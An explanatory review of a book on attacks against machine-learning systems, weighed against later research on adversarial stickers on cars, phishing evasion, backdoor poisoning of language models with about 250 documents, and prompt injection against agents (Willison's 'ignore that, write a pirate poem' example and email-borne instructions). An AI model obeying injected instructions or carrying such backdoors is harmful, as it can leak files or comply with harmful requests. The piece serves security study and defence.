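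According to McHale, the book says an attacker can poison a model by altering 0.1% of its training data. In work published the same year, Anderson, Carlini and colleagues needed to alter far less for narrow attacks on single pictures. The book also argues that more complex models are more vulnerable to both poisoning and adversarial examples, so a developer cannot expect better performance to bring better security. On the podcast, Siva Kumar gave the games software company Unity as an example of what bad data can cost. It accidentally trained a model on bad data, had to build a new one and lost millions of dollars. No attacker was involved, so the case doesn't show how likely an attack is.

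Siva Kumar and Anderson write in Chapter 5 that machine learning experts agree that adversarial examples are hard to detect and to defend against. They open the chapter with Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, who told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2019 that blocking such attacks was easy and that a system should exclude anything that looks like one. They call him "quite mistaken". Musk's filter would have to tell an attack from ordinary use, and McHale writes in notes on the chapter that the two look the same. New defences appear, but attackers eventually break them.

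McHale reports that experts consider defence impossible, but the chapter only calls it "hard". The difference matters to anyone deciding whether defence is worth paying for. He also writes in his notes that JASON, a group of about 50 scientists who advise the US Department of Defense, told the department that protecting AI from foreign attack was impossible. He may be exaggerating there too.

The authors attribute the defender's trouble partly to what they call information asymmetry. A defender has to protect every part of the system, while an attacker needs only one gap. Defenders also think about what the system should do, whereas attackers look at what it actually does. Some companies tried to reverse the advantage by keeping their models secret. Siva Kumar told the podcast that counting on secrecy was "a faulty assumption", because black-box attacks tend to be very effective. He pointed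 to Nicolas Papernot, now a professor at the University of Toronto, who learned about machine learning from YouTube videos as a graduate student and later broke some of the best systems of the time.

Secrecy helps so little partly because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an adversarial example made for one model often fools another with a different design and training data. An attacker can therefore develop adversarial examples on their own model, which they can inspect fully, and try them on the secret one. One of the book's headings is "Bargain-Bin Models Will Do".

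Siva Kumar is right that an attacker can start with little knowledge, but that doesn't mean the attack will usually succeed. Anderson's own black-box attack on a malware classifier failed on most files. The stop sign attack doesn't support the point either, because Eykholt and colleagues needed access to the classifiers' internals and left open whether their method would work without it. Secrecy may still make an attack slower and less reliable, even if it is a poor defense to depend on.

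### Who has a reason to fix it?

In Chapter 6, the authors turn from mathematics to business incentives. They argue that companies earn more from new features than from security, which customers cannot easily see. According to McHale's notes, they compare this to Windows, whose programmers know about security but cannot stop to repair old features because Microsoft is racing Apple to add new ones. (Siva Kumar still worked for Microsoft when the book came out.) According to the same notes, there are also no repeatable tests of how secure an AI model is, so a company that did spend money on security would struggle to prove it to a buyer.

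The people who would suffer from an attack have little say in the laws that govern AI. McHale reports the book's point that technology companies can afford to lobby over those laws, while the people whom the systems judge mostly cannot.

Existing defences may also protect some groups less than others. In one example from the book, a defence considered good protected the faces of white men 70% of the time and those of Black women 17% of the time. An average can hide a gap like this. If nine in ten of the test faces belonged to the first group and the rest to the second, the defence would score about 65% overall. The example comes from a single model, so it does not show how common such gaps are, but it gives buyers a reason to ask for results by group.

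If companies have little reason to act, it may take a disaster to force them. The last chapter, *The Big One*, opens with a warning given to the US Senate on May 19, 1998. Seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Weak Computer Security in Government* (1998) lists the hearing and its witnesses. It was among the first hearings in Congress to deal specifically with computer security, according to the National Security Archive (2019). The chairman, Fred Thompson, asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. Mudge said they could, and that one of them could do it "with just a few packets", CBS News reported.

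The senators took the warning seriously at the time, and Thompson said they would have to do something about it. The Washington Post (2015) called what followed "a tragedy of missed opportunity" and said the world was still suffering the consequences 17 years later. This strongly supports the claim that experts can warn clearly and still change little, but it gives weaker support to the idea that one great disaster will bring reform, because in the Post's account the harm built up over years and the internet stayed insecure.

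There were reasons for doubt in 1998, too. A news report carried by LWN found that the session covered many dangers but few solutions. Schneier (1998), who would write the book's foreword 25 years later, responded to the hackers' boast in *Click Here to Bring Down the Internet* by comparing them to a demolition expert who had said he could drop every bridge in the United States in a couple of days. People who know how to build things generally know how to destroy them, and the bridges were still standing. Likewise, proof that an attack using adversarial examples can work does not show that anyone will carry it out.

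### What the authors recommend

According to its subtitle, the book covers what to do about attacks. One technical answer is adversarial retraining, which means adding adversarial examples to the training data, as Anderson's team had done with its malware classifier. According to the index, Siva Kumar and Anderson cover it on two pages. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on handwritten digits, the error rate on their quick attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But the retrained network was still 81.4% confident on average when it was wrong, and an attacker could switch to a method it had not been trained on.

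The discussion of retraining is in a section called "Swiss Cheese", after an old idea in safety engineering. Every layer of protection has holes, but several layers together may stop what any one would miss. According to the book's contents list, the section takes up about three pages at the end of Chapter 5, while the three chapters on how systems fail take up nearly 80. An appendix adds four pages of "big-picture questions".

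Both men gave mostly organisational advice when they discussed the book. Siva Kumar told Afternoon Cyber Tea that AI was "old wine" in a new bottle for security staff, who should ask whether a company builds software securely, has a team ready to respond to incidents and gives its engineers advice they can act on. Anderson wanted leaders to know the risk and start with basic security practice, including the limits on data and automatic actions that he also recommended at Robust Intelligence. In a webinar on the book, the two men organised the subject under three traditional aims of computer security: keeping information confidential, keeping it correct and keeping systems available.

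This advice is sensible but not very specific. On the podcast, neither man said how robust a model should be before a company uses it, or how much a company should spend. A manager would know which questions to ask but would still need a specialist to judge the answers. The general direction does follow from the argument, however, because a company can still limit the damage a fooled model can do if nobody can make the model hard to fool.

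The authors do not want people to avoid AI in the meantime. They compare it to the internet in 1999, when, as Anderson told the story, one 15-year-old installed a backdoor in a US Defense Department system and another knocked Amazon, CNN, eBay and Yahoo offline, both for fun. Worse attacks followed, but so did better defences, and he thought people had been right to use the internet anyway.

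## How was the book received, and have its warnings held up?

Many prominent people praised the book, but hardly anyone independent seems to have reviewed it. It had 16 endorsements, at least four from people with ties to Siva Kumar or Anderson. Kevin Scott was chief technology officer of Microsoft, where Siva Kumar worked, and Mark Russinovich held the same post at Azure, Anderson's old division. Nate Fick had run Endgame, where Anderson was chief scientist. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, co-founded the Berkman Klein Center, where Siva Kumar is an affiliate.

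The other endorsers included Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Shanahan praised the book's "concrete, feasible recommendations". He also wrote of "the certainty of pervasive adversarial AI attacks", a stronger claim than the later evidence supports.

The blogger Curtis McHale, who had no evident tie to the authors, rated the book "MAYBE". He liked its case that AI systems are brittle and that the people who invest in them exaggerate what they can do, and he has linked at least three later blog posts to it. His main complaint was about the sources, which the book lists at a web address instead of printing. The address had stopped working when he tried it, and it still didn't work some weeks after he emailed the authors. He found the list elsewhere, but it didn't show which source supported which statement.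 Jason Chan, a former head of security at Netflix, praised the book's "plenty of references" in his endorsement. Both men may be right, since a long list of sources can still be of little use for checking a particular number.

There is little sign of a wider debate about the book, and its Goodreads discussion page is empty. Later research is better evidence of whether the book was right.

### Stickers on real cars

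The researchers behind the book's famous stop-sign attack had fooled only classifiers they had built themselves. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried similar attacks on commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models from a list of five that includes the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. They do not say which four, to protect the manufacturers.

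They tested hiding attacks, in which stickers stop a car from detecting a sign at all. Carmakers keep their software secret, so the team designed the stickers to fool two public sign detectors and then tried them on the cars. They used three published methods, SIB, FTE and RP2, which came from the researchers behind the book's stop sign. Nobody had released the code for any of them, so the team rebuilt all three.

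Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, making five pairings of car and sign. Three methods and two detectors brought the total to 30 set-ups. The team drove each car towards the sign three times per set-up, at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park. The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack method | Success against unfamiliar models in the original paper | Set-ups that worked on the cars |
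|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.7%) |

Both successful set-ups hid the stop sign from the same car, each in three out of three attempts. No attack hid the speed limit sign from that car. FTE's developers had reported fooling a commercial car, but the method failed on all four cars here.

Wang and colleagues think one reason for the failures is that many cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If the attack works with probability p at each of n moments, and the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

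pⁿ

If an attack has a 90% chance of fooling the classifier at each of ten independent moments, it has only a 35% chance of fooling it all ten times. In the book's stop sign experiment, the stickers made the classifier misread the sign in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. If the classifier read "Stop" in even a few of the other frames, a car that stored earlier detections would still have had a record of the sign.

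Memory instead helps an attacker who wants a car to see a sign that isn't there, because one success is enough. If a fake sign has probability p of working at each of n moments, the chance that it works at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 10% chance at each of ten moments, that comes to 65%.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign detection, and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The sample is also small, with one model from each of four brands. The team estimates that its results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by all five brands on the list.

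An older paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. Siva Kumar and Anderson overstated the original experiment, but stickers can fool some commercial systems, although an attacker would have trouble knowing which ones.

### Do attackers need adversarial examples?

Anderson had helped write one of the strongest challenges to the book's emphasis, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which Apruzzese and colleagues presented in February 2023, three months before the book came out. Computing a gradient means calculating which small changes to an input will most increase a model's error, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. According to slides by Apruzzese and colleagues, the idea for the paper came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept saying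 that "real attackers guess".

They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses image classifiers to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands. In July 2022 the detector checked hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the authors went through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

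The tricks on those 100 pages were crude. The attackers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the name on 16. Phishers have used similar tricks against text-reading software for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain, because they cannot tell from a finished page whether its maker calculated or guessed. A more serious weakness is that their sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A really good adversarial example would make the detector confident that a phishing page was safe, much as the altered panda produced a confident wrong answer, so it would not have been in the sample. The study is good evidence that many attackers use simple tricks, but much weaker evidence that none use sophisticated ones.

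The paper also describes Facebook's defences against spam, which suggest why calculation may not be worth the trouble. Facebook first checks whether a program is doing the posting, whether the account is fake or stolen, and whether the account behaves like a spammer's. Classifiers judge the content last. An attacker who alters a picture to fool a classifier still has to get past the other checks, and if the post disappears, the attacker can't tell which check caught it.

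The third case was the 2021 evasion competition, where contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winning team of two used 320 queries and the third-placed contestant, who worked alone, used 608, so the winners' attack was more efficient by the usual academic measure. But a criminal would probably care more about time, and the third-placed contestant finished on day 12, while the winners finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how others did.

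Academic researchers had mostly studied other problems. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 63% used images and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion. One in five tested a real system, and three papers gave a cost in money.

Anderson and one of his co-authors, Kevin Roundy of Norton, presented the phishing study to a security industry audience in an April 2023 Robust Intelligence talk, *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* The claim that no real attacker is known to have used gradients this way was still being repeated in 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that detects network intrusions, where attackers can rarely see the model or even query it. But that paper cites Apruzzese for the claim, so it adds no independent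 evidence.

None of this makes AI systems safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, without computing gradients. In Anderson's 2018 malware experiment, random changes worked almost as well as his trained agent. If guessing works, defenders have just as much to worry about, but they should test their systems against simple attacks first.

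### The software around the model

Schneier, who wrote the book's foreword, had made a related argument in Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, a 2020 essay he reposted in February 2023. Someone who wants a car to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign could design stickers or break into the computer and swap the two labels. Schneier thinks the break-in is far easier, and it would work even on a model that no sticker could fool. He compares this to cryptography, where mathematicians break codes in academic papers but real attackers exploit the software that runs them.

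He still wants people to study attacks on models. Someone who sends a model a misleading input is using the system as its owner intended, which is safer for the attacker than breaking into a network. Such an attack may also be easier to repeat against many targets.

Siva Kumar and Anderson seem to concede at least part of this. Their last chapter has a section called "Software, All the Way Down", and the layered protection and ordinary security practice they recommend would also cover the surrounding software. The disagreement is mostly about emphasis. The book has a whole chapter on subtle adversarial examples, and the publisher's description calls the threat to AI systems the "single greatest" they face, so a reader could easily come away more worried about adversarial examples than about basic security such as passwords.

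### How much poison does it take?

The book may have been too optimistic about data poisoning. Its figure of 0.1% of the training data is an enormous amount of text for a large language model. If an attacker always needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, and included Nicholas Carlini, who had led the study of web-scale poisoning with Anderson. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

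Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The aim was to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the trigger does. The model would write normally until it was given the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. At the book's rate of 0.1%, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many.

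With other backdoors, the team again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another, which they planted during the later training that turns a model into an assistant, made it comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse.

The book's figure of 0.1% may well be enough to poison a model, and researchers were still using it in 2024, but it makes the attack sound much harder than it is for a large model. The results also only partly support the book's view that complex models are more vulnerable, since the larger models were neither harder nor easier to poison than the small ones, at least by number of documents.

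The study doesn't show that someone could plant a dangerous backdoor in a leading commercial model. Such models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and making one produce gibberish is more a nuisance than a catastrophe. Further training on clean text also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues poisoned the data themselves, so they did not test whether an outsider could get bad data past a company's filters. Carlini, Anderson and their co-authors had studied how bad data could get in, and the two studies together make a stronger case than either alone.

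### Defences in 2026

The book's pessimism about defence has held up well. In 2020 Schneier expected the science to settle down eventually, as it had in cryptography. As of 2026, no general method makes a model reliably resist hostile inputs. Developers can make attacks harder with extra training and filters, but persistent attackers still get through.

Sander Schulhoff, who ran an early prompt injection competition, goes further in *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*, from Lenny's Newsletter, arguing that the guardrails companies buy do not work. That would include products like Robust Intelligence's AI firewall. Schulhoff has an interest too, since large companies use his dataset to test their systems. His judgement also seems too harsh if most attackers are guessing. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers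 with limited knowledge, because they are the most common. A company can reasonably buy such a filter, as long as the model has no access to anything that would make the filter's failure disastrous.

### Prompt injection and agents

The book's largest gap is prompt injection. None of the chapter or section titles in Siva Kumar and Anderson mentions it or AI agents, because they wrote the book before ChatGPT took off. But by 2025 prompt injection topped a widely used list of security risks for language models. RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry's Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability* helps to explain this ranking, and SE Radio's *Sourabh Satish on Prompt Injection* (2025) discusses it.

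Willison, a software developer, describes a program that instructs a language model to translate whatever a user types into French. A user types an instruction to ignore that and tell a poem about a pirate, and the model does so. This works because the developer's instructions and the user's text reach the model as one stream of words, and the model can't reliably distinguish which instructions to follow. A pirate poem is harmless, but the same trick is serious if the program can read private files or send messages.

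This is a different weakness from the one in the panda picture. The attacker doesn't have to calculate anything, and the model may interpret the text correctly. Willison's interviewer mentions a case that falls in between, an image that looks plain white to a person but contains instructions in a slightly different shade, which ChatGPT can read and follow.

Prompt injection fits the book's title and broader argument, since an attacker can take control of a system through its ordinary inputs without finding a bug in the code. It also fits Anderson's other paper, because anyone who can write a sentence can try it. While reading the book, McHale wondered whether someone could use it to trick the AI search in Notion, a note-taking program, into revealing data from other customers' workspaces.

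Attacks on agents can do more harm because agents act on what they read. A fooled image classifier gives one wrong answer, and the harm depends on what people or other programs do with it. An agent that reads an email containing a hostile instruction might forward a confidential file, delete records or pass the instruction on to another agent. The book's warnings about trusting AI too much apply to agents, but a reader in 2026 would have to look elsewhere for ways to limit what an agent can do.
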